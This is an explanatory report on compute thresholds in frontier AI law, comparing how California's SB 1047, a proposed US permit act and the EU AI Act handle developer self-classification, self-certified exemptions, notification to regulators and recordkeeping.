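# Self-certified exemptions and recordkeeping for frontier AI training runs

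## Compute thresholds and who decides whether a training run is covered

Laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models usually apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. The developer is normally the first to know whether a model exceeds the threshold, and often the only one, because it holds the figures needed to tell. Some laws and bills also allow exemptions for models that exceed the threshold but pose little danger, and the developer tends to be the first to judge whether a model qualifies. How far a regulator can rely on these judgements depends on what the developer must record and whom it must tell.

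### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its output. For a language model, the longest stage is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples.

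Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second then corresponds to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Dividing 10^25 by that figure gives about 53,000, the number of these chips that a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy for a week. The run would need more in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed in real training.

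### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. But developers can test a model's capabilities only after they have built it. They can estimate its training compute earlier, from the plan for the run, and can calculate it before release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers can therefore predict early on whether a law will cover a model, which also makes it hard for them to claim later that they were surprised.

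Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high enough threshold leaves out universities and small firms without naming them. Capability also rises roughly with compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute spent on training and the size of the model's prediction errors. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, where early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

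Compute thresholds have well-known weaknesses. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that such nested proxies drift from their purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute; one estimate in the law journal article is that this is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Developers can also use more compute after training and less during it. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that compensates by using more compute on each answer.

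Heim and Koessler accept most of this but still defend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. They think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. If they are right, a threshold will cover some harmless models, so a law needs a way to exempt them. It will also miss some dangerous models, and an exemption procedure can't fix that.

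### The thresholds in law and the models above them

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.

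Nobody publishes an official list of the models above either threshold. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from what developers disclose. Its list runs only to mid-2025.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Models at or above it, Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 | Projection for the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | 33 | 103 to 306 (median 165) |
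| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | 2 | 45 to 148 (median 81) |

The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI lists 22 other models that it thinks fall under 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

These counts are certainly too low for late 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. The estimate assumes a cluster with a peak speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, running for three months at 40% of that peak. At that rate, the cluster would cross the EU threshold in about 17 hours and the American one in about a week.

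The projections come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which extrapolates the world's total AI compute at a median growth rate of about 4.1 times a year, allocates a share to training, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The projections cover models released anywhere in the world, so they overstate the number that any one law reaches, although companies that modify existing models could raise that number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80.

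A fixed line therefore produces more coverage decisions each year, and a growing share of them will concern models well behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a line that moved with the largest training run, staying at a tenth of its compute, would cover only 14 to 16 models a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, advised raising the EU line to 10^26, largely for this reason. When Bertuzzi wrote, the Commission had not committed to any change.

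### Two judgements and four arrangements

A developer that wants to stay outside a rule can conclude either that its training run is below the compute threshold or that the run is above it but the model is harmless. Laws and commentary often use the term "self-assessment" for both, but the two conclusions require quite different evidence.

The first conclusion requires calculating the run's total compute, either from how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently, or from the size of the model and its training data. Two competent people with the same records should arrive at similar totals, although the counting rules leave room for disagreement when a total is close to the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has started a run and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a developer may have to classify itself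 based on a plan.

Judging a model harmless is a prediction that depends on what the model can do, what others might get it to do after further training, and how much danger is acceptable. Competent people with the same records may well disagree, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. An inspector would need the test results and the reasoning behind the judgment, because a chip log is of very little use in checking it.

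For either judgement, a law can choose among four arrangements, which run from loose to strict as follows.

- **Self-classification with no record.** The developer decides, tells nobody and need not write anything down. The law that the California Legislature passed in 2025 works this way for a developer that believes it is under the line, since the duties fall only on those who meet the definition.
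- **Documented self-exemption.** The developer still decides alone, but must put its reasons in writing and keep them for inspection. Operators of American nuclear plants do this when they make certain changes without prior approval and keep a written evaluation of why the change needed none.
- **Self-certification to a regulator.** The developer signs a statement that it meets the conditions, and the exemption takes effect without anyone's approval. Early drafts of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have worked like this for models that developers judged safe enough.
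- **Exemption only on the regulator's approval.** The developer makes its case and the regulator decides. The EU AI Act comes close to this for models above its line, because a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk and the Commission may reject the argument.

In practice, the four arrangements differ in the records and accountability they create. Under self-classification, the only records are whatever the developer happened to keep. Documented self-exemption produces a file. Under self-certification, the regulator also learns that the file exists, and a named person is answerable for any false statement. Approval adds an official decision that a court can review.

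### The missing file

The central difficulty is that a developer who wrongly stays outside the rules files nothing, so the regulator cannot tell it apart from one that correctly calculated that it was below the threshold, or one that never did the calculation. If a developer files a notification that understates its compute, officials at least have a figure to check. Erben and colleagues therefore treat checking declared totals and searching for undeclared runs as separate problems.

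Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers help most where a record already exists and the regulator has some reason to ask for it.

Outsiders can sometimes supply a reason to question a developer by estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, but these estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese language model, which would put the model over the EU threshold, but training had actually taken 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under it. Even with better sources, Epoch AI rates only nine of its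 33 estimates as high-precision and marks ten as speculative. Such an estimate could justify a question to the developer but could hardly support a fine, and the developer's answer would be difficult to check without records from the time of the run.

Critics have made a broader form of this complaint about the EU AI Act. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

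### The case for letting developers judge

There are still good reasons to leave the first judgement with developers, and the most pressing is probably the shortage of expertise in government. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They cannot examine every run near a threshold that well over a hundred models may exceed by 2028. They would also start out knowing less about each run than the engineers who planned it.

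Permit requirements could also cause delays. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, under which developers of higher-compute models would submit a safety plan and wait for a permit before training or deployment. If the permit office were understaffed, an expensive cluster could stand idle while the office worked through its queue, delaying harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

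Developers also have proprietary information to protect. Erben and colleagues note that this may include a model's structure and the size of its training data, both of which are needed to calculate compute independently from the model's design. Figures on chips and running time are usually less sensitive. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the law requires.

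Cost is the weakest objection to a rule that requires only records. Training at this scale is so expensive that, as Erben and colleagues observe, any major developer will keep careful accounts of its compute and of the efficiency it achieves. Requiring developers to preserve those accounts, with a page explaining the conclusion drawn from them, would add little expense. It would not delay a run, and it would reveal no secrets as long as the file stays on the developer's premises until an inspector asks for it. A written case that a model is harmless would cost more, since it requires tests that a developer might otherwise skip.

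## California's SB 1047 and its limited duty exemption

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. The bill included a proposed exemption that would let developers declare a very large model harmless before training it. The exemption's name and standard changed as the bill moved through the legislature. This section examines the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, which used the name "limited duty exemption".

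Under that text, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

### What a developer had to decide

Section 22603(a) let a developer decide before training began that its model qualified for the exemption if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The listed harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal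 for a human. Other threats of comparable severity also counted.

The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, the addition of tools and further training. The bill put no upper limit on that training. Read literally, the requirement was impossible to meet, because nobody can rule out what a model might do after someone trains it for ten times as long. A court would probably have inferred some limit, but developers could not know what it would be.

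Under the bill, a developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model that the bill did not cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a model that already had an exemption. The bill did not make clear whether this comparison was the only ground for an exemption before training or just a sufficient one.

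The comparison with an uncovered model would have exempted few models. Strong benchmark performance alone could make a model covered, so an uncovered model was by definition fairly weak. To score below it on everything, a covered model would have had to use more than 10^26 operations and still perform worse than models trained on less. That might happen with an inefficient method or a very specialised model, but most developers would have needed a reference model that was already exempt.

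Section 22603(c) let a developer obtain that earlier exemption without comparing its model to one that was already exempt. The developer could begin training without an exemption, follow all the bill's safety duties, test the finished model, and claim the exemption if the tests supported it. The company with the most capable harmless model would probably have done this testing, and companies with less capable models would have claimed exemptions by comparison.

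### The duties that fell away and the evidence that remained

A developer that claimed the exemption before training was excused from most of the bill's duties. It did not have to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, build a way to shut the model down, or write a safety and security protocol and send it to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. It also did not have to put the required safeguards in place before release or certify its compliance each year.

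Section 22603(c) required developers to test a model's capabilities after training only if the model had no exemption. A developer that predicted its model would be harmless could therefore claim the exemption without later having to test whether the prediction was right.

An exempt developer still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, publish its prices if it sold access to the model, and comply with the bill's whistleblower protections. But theft of an exempt model's weights did not have to be reported.

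A developer claiming the exemption before training had to send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its decision. The bill did not specify how detailed that statement had to be. If the developer claimed the exemption after training, the filing had to include the specific methods and results of the capability tests, and the developer's protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill thus required less evidence for the judgement made before training, even though that judgement was less certain.

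The bill did not require an exempt developer to keep the evidence behind its certificate. Its seven-year retention rule applied only to operators of large computing clusters and covered records of their dealings with customers. The Division had to review annual certificates, which exempt developers did not file. The bill gave it no express duty to review exemption certificates and no express power to demand the evidence for them.

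A developer that kept no records to support its exemption would have broken no rule, and an investigator might have had only the certificate to work from. A sensible developer would still have kept records, because the Attorney General could have sued a company that relied on an unreasonable exemption. A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

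The threat of perjury has limited force here because perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, and a sincere forecast that turns out wrong does not qualify. It has more force against false statements of fact, such as a claim to have run tests that never took place. The bill also did not specify who had to sign the exemption certificate, although it required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the annual certificate for models without an exemption.

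### Errors made in good faith

The bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error in its forecast as compliant if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until the developer met the duties for models without an exemption.

There is a good case for such a clause, because if an honest mistake carried the same penalty as a false claim, a developer that discovered its mistake would have a strong reason to say nothing. But the 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovered the error. Dangerous abilities may become apparent only after users have worked with a model for months, and by then the automatic protection would have expired. The developer also had no duty to run the tests that would have revealed the error in time.

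A developer that missed the deadline could still have defended itself. Under section 22603(h), an exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, or foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), the Division, or an expert body that NIST or the Division cited. Because the clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding, a company could in principle have been liable for overlooking a danger that a rival had discovered and kept private.

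Stopping the model would also have helped only with copies the developer controlled. If the developer had already released the weights publicly, downloaded copies would have stayed in circulation. Theft was also a risk, because the mistaken exemption would have freed the developer from the bill's security requirements throughout training.

### Forecasts and chains of exemptions

A developer can't measure a model's benchmark scores before training it, so the comparison with an exempt model rested on a forecast, which could be wrong because specific skills can appear abruptly. A company could predict with some confidence that a far weaker model would stay below the exempt model, but one planned to be just below it could easily end up above it.

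Exemptions could also form a chain. Model A might earn one through testing, model B's developer might claim one by comparison with A, and model C's developer might claim one by comparison with B. One might worry that each model would be slightly stronger than the last until a dangerous model qualified.

If the forecasts are right, requiring lower scores on all benchmarks prevents this. B must score below A on every benchmark and C must score below B, so C must also score below A. Likewise, general capability may stay level along the chain but cannot rise. No model in the chain, however long, can exceed the first one on anything the benchmarks measure, provided everyone uses the same benchmarks and runs them the same way.

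Forecasting errors weaken that guarantee. Suppose A scores 60 on some test. B's developer predicts 58 and claims an exemption, but B scores 62. If nobody reports the error, C's developer can predict 61, claim an exemption by comparison with B, and end up at 65. Each claim looked proper when the developer made it, yet C scores five points higher than A. Public benchmark scores would expose some of these errors, since companies like to advertise good results. But the bill created no public register of exempt models, so outsiders might not have known which scores to compare. The bill also did not settle what would happen to C's exemption if B's turned out to be invalid.

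The condition would also have missed dangers that general benchmarks do not measure, because it relied on tests "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. A model trained heavily on virology or software exploits might score below the reference model on every such test and still be more useful to an attacker. The requirement of no greater general capability would not obviously rule it out either, because its advantage is specialised. The broader duty to exclude hazardous capabilities should have applied to such a model, but the text allowed a developer to read the benchmark comparison as sufficient by itself.

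The treatment of derivative models left a larger gap. The April text counted any modified copy of an existing model as a derivative, and the main safety duties applied only to models that were not derivatives. Someone could therefore have taken an exempt model, trained it for much longer and treated the result as a derivative, without any benchmark comparison. The 5 June version narrowed this gap by no longer counting a model as a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original.

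In other respects the condition was too strict. Benchmark scores are noisy, and the word "all" left no room for an unlucky result. For example, a model slightly weaker than the reference might have a 90% chance of scoring lower on any one test. Across 20 independent tests, it would have only about a 12% chance of scoring lower on every one (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Real test results are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a harmless model could still fail because of one good score. It would also fail if both models got full marks on any test, because an equal score was not a lower one.

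### How the exemption changed and disappeared

The exemption went through at least three versions before a committee removed it.

| Text | Name | Decision before training | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Positive safety determination | The developer had to consider whether it could make one | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability |
| 16 April 2024 | Limited duty exemption | The developer could choose whether to consider it | The same |
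| 5 June 2024 | Limited duty exemption | The same | Provide reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one |
| Committee amendments, hearing of 18 June 2024 | None | No exemption available | Every covered model needs a risk assessment before use or release |

The earlier name suggested that the developer was vouching for the model's safety. The 8 April draft had already applied the penalty of perjury to the filing developers made before training, and the 16 April amendments extended it to the certificates they filed later.

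In June, the California Legislature loosened the standard from excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also limited coverage to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. It removed the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, which left no tests on which to base the comparison. A developer's claim would in effect have depended on its model having "equal or lesser general capability" than the reference model, but the bill did not define general capability.

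Another June change allowed upward drift in a new way. The April text compared the harm a model could enable with what an attacker could do without any covered model. The June text compared it with what an attacker could do without a covered model that did not qualify for an exemption, so exempt models became part of the baseline. On a literal reading, a developer could then release a model that made an attack slightly easier than existing exempt models did, and argue that the difference was not significant. That model would join the baseline for the next one. The definition's wording did not prevent this, though the required safety margin might have.

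Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its hearing analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), gives two reasons. One is that developers had to judge whether a model qualified before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group opposed to the bill, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified, but could not train the model until deciding that it did.

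The Chamber was wrong about the second half of its objection. A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it followed the safety duties, and could claim the exemption afterwards based on tests. The objection is a sound criticism of exemptions based on forecasts made before training, but it does not justify abolishing those based on tests of a finished model. The committee's amendments removed both kinds of exemption.

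The committee's other reason was that the whole bill rested on the assumption that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same analysis, where the committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". For that case, the committee had in mind the Frontier Model Division's proposed power to change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, which would have let a public body decide when a whole class of models no longer needed scrutiny.

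### The dispute over the removal

Some supporters of the bill thought removing the exemption was a mistake. They expected most of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be harmless, and had counted on the exemption to free those models from the bill's requirements. They considered it central to the bill because it would let the law focus on models with dangerous capabilities despite the crude compute threshold. Without it, a company training a model well behind the leaders would have to write a full safety protocol and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. These supporters argued that this raised compliance costs without making anyone safer, because the company could satisfy the remaining rules just by showing that its model was too weak to cause the listed harms.

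The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by contrast, maintained that the bill's requirements were not onerous, that they largely matched what leading developers already claimed to do, and that they affected only models costing over $100 million in compute. A basic risk assessment is inexpensive relative to that figure, but outside audits and security strong enough to resist serious attackers may not be.

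Whether removing the exemption improved safety depends on how often developers would have misjudged their models. Assessing an exempt model would have added little beyond a record if the model really was harmless, but if the developer was wrong, the assessment might have been the only step that revealed the mistake, because an exemption before training removed the duty to test. A later version of the bill also required developers to keep details of how they had tested a covered model, which the exemption clauses had never done. Removing the exemption therefore probably brought some safety benefit, contrary to the critics' claim.

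The critics still have a strong point about exemptions claimed after training. A developer that had followed the safety duties, tested its model and filed the results would already have produced most of the evidence a regulator needs. If the bill had kept that exemption and required developers to preserve their test records, developers of harmless models would have avoided the continuing costs, and regulators would still have had records to inspect.

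The Legislature passed the bill without the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Restoring the exemption would not have addressed that objection, since it could only have reduced the number of large models the bill covered. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, did not include the exemption either.

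### An exemption based on use

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, included a different kind of exemption in its proposed federal permit law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, describes a "fast-track" form of less than two pages for systems that are clearly not dangerous, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators.

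*Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* pointed to this kind of provision in reply to a critic who complained that the proposal would regulate harmless software. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, wrote that the proposal explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather forecasting models. A developer of such a system would not have had to predict benchmark scores or compare its model with anyone else's, and officials could have processed a short form quickly.

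Sorting systems by purpose has its own weakness. As thezvi objects, the danger depends mainly on what a system can do, and an official reading the form may be unable to tell whether the developer will use it only as described. A weather model trained on atmospheric data can do little besides forecast weather, so its stated purpose is good evidence that it is harmless. But a search engine built on a general language model may retain all of that model's other abilities, and a two-page description would not reveal them.

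## The EU AI Act: notifying the Commission and documenting an exemption

The EU AI Act has two procedures for a company that believes its technology is less dangerous than the law presumes. The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, and only the Commission can exempt it from the extra duties for such models. The provider of an AI system for a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, can exempt itself if it documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

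### Notification above the threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

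Under the binding rule in the European Commission's *Article 52* (official page, with the text as amended in July 2026), the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the requirement has been met.

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that interprets the Act differently may have to defend its interpretation in court.

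Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the model's total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, because it will already have allocated its computing resources by then. Smaller experimental runs may come earlier. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts at that point. A provider that finalized a plan on 1 March to use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training did not begin until April.

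The notification should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The Act does not explicitly require either, though a provider could hardly show that it had crossed a numerical threshold without giving a number. The guidelines do not require the underlying records, such as logs of chip use. The Commission therefore starts with a declared total and an account of the method, and must request anything else it needs to check them.

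If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The Commission takes the view that the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be long before officials found out, although enforcement may be delayed until they do.

### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider can include in its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the requirement. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced.

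The provider must supply the evidence. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. They also strongly recommend including any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, training data size and preparation, and the tools it is expected to use. The Commission will then assess whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a close case should go against the provider.

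Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, whether the provider has already built them or only plans to. Suppose a model can give useful help with a cyberattack and its provider trains it to refuse such requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the refusal training to meet its duties. The rule is sensible because people can often remove or get around safeguards, and an exempt provider would no longer have to check whether they still worked.

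The duties also continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. Unlike a developer under the April 2024 version of California's SB 1047, a European provider benefits from an optimistic forecast only if officials find it convincing.

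Even after the Commission accepts an exemption, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse the decision. It may also designate the model later under Annex XIII of the Act, whose criteria include a model's size and number of users.

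The procedure's timing is a problem, however, because a provider that notifies before training, as the guidelines expect, has to argue from forecasts. Under Article 52, the provider presents its arguments with the notification, and only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have the right to request a reassessment after six months. The Act does not expressly let other providers argue again once they have tested the finished model. The Commission could presumably agree to look at new evidence, but a provider cannot count on that. The Californian bill handled this better because it let a developer claim an exemption after testing.

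Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A slow decision does little harm to safety, because the duties stay in force in the meantime, but it could make the exemption useless to a provider whose model is obsolete within a year.

### An exception that may become common

The European Commission expects the standard for the "most advanced models" to change as capabilities increase, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used roughly 1% of the compute estimated for Anthropic's Mythos, so its provider would have a reasonable case for exemption.

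That helps companies well behind the leaders. But a relative standard measures a model's rank, and a model that could help an attacker does not become safer when competitors release stronger ones. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a similar weakness, because exempt models became part of the baseline for judging later ones. The European version is less worrying because an official decides and can still designate the model on other grounds.

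Reviewing these cases could also strain the AI Office's small safety staff. Article 52 describes them as exceptional, but the providers of many models expected to cross the threshold by 2028 could make the same argument. Raising the threshold would deal with most such cases at once. Article 51 lets the Commission raise it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

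Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet. The article does not require the Commission to publish the arguments for exemption it has accepted, so even with a complete list, an outsider could not tell whether the Commission had exempted a large model missing from it or did not know about the model.

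### Below the threshold

A provider that estimates its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to file. Under the guidelines, it should still closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats any further development by the same provider as work on the same model, so the compute used is added to the model's total. Another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training would bring this model to 1.05 × 10^25, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this would happen.

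The European Commission also expects providers to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties behind their estimates, which may be off by up to 30%. If every provider did so, an inspector could ask for the calculation and see why the provider thought it was below the threshold.

Article 52 itself does not require a provider below the threshold to estimate its compute, write the estimate down or keep it. A provider that never did the calculation has not breached the article if its model was below the threshold. If the model was above it, ignorance is a poor defence, because the two-week notification period also runs from when the model meets the requirement, whatever the provider knew. But the Commission would have to discover the breach without a notification.

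The AI Office might get some help from the general technical documentation, which it can request and which the Act requires for smaller general-purpose models too. Models released under a free and open-source licence are excepted if they do not have systemic risk and meet certain other conditions. This makes an error about compute more serious, because a company that wrongly places its open model below 10^25 FLOP will conclude that it need not notify anyone, and may also conclude that it need not prepare this documentation. To qualify for the exception, the company must publish the model's weights and architecture, so outsiders can at least work out the model's size. They would still need to know how much data it was trained on to estimate its training compute.

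The duty to notify may also cover some models below the compute threshold, because it applies to models with high-impact capabilities and the threshold is only one way to establish them. Read literally, the article could require notification of a very efficiently trained model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and matched the best in the world. The Commission takes a narrower view in a footnote to its guidelines. Until it adopts other thresholds or benchmarks, it treats compute as the only trigger, either for a new model or for a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This is simpler for providers, since counting operations is easier than ranking a model against its rivals, but a court could disagree. The Commission can still designate a capable model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

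### Self-exemption for systems in high-risk areas

Article 6 applies to AI systems, which are finished products such as a recruitment tool, not to the general-purpose models that may run inside them. Its rules do not depend on training compute. Annex III lists areas in which the Act generally treats a system as high-risk, including employment, education, access to credit, policing and migration.

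Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing material for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. A program that files job applications by vacancy might be exempt, but one that ranks applicants by likely performance would not be.

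Under Article 6(4), the provider must document this assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, and must give the documentation to a national authority on request. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, but it doesn't need anyone's approval for the exemption.

The conditions leave plenty of room for judgement. It is not obvious where preparing an assessment ends and influencing it begins, and a provider has a financial reason to draw that line in its own favour. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* for comment, with practical examples to help providers classify their systems.

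### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several amendments to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). One of them would have abolished registration for systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request.

The main argument for abolition was the burden on providers. If a system really poses no significant risk, its provider arguably should not have to fill in a form designed for supervising risky ones. The written assessment would also have remained available to authorities, so they would not have lost the evidence.

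An authority can demand an assessment only if it knows which company to ask. Without the register, it would have had to find exempted systems through complaints, press reports or its own searches. A provider also has less reason to be careful if it can exempt itself without anyone else knowing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the amendments, describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

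The cost argument was weak because the form was so short. The original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, had nine items, most of them names, contact details and basic facts about the product. The only item that required any real writing was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and the provider would already have documented its full reasoning.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both restored the duty to register, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the agreement. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

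The Commission did get a shorter form. The current list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* leaves out the summary of reasons and the countries where the provider offers the system.

| What a self-exempting provider must do | Original Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final amendments, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the assessment and show it on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
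| Register the system and its intended purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name the Article 6(3) condition it relies on | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarise its reasons in the register | Yes | No | No |
| List the EU countries where the system is available | Yes | No | No |

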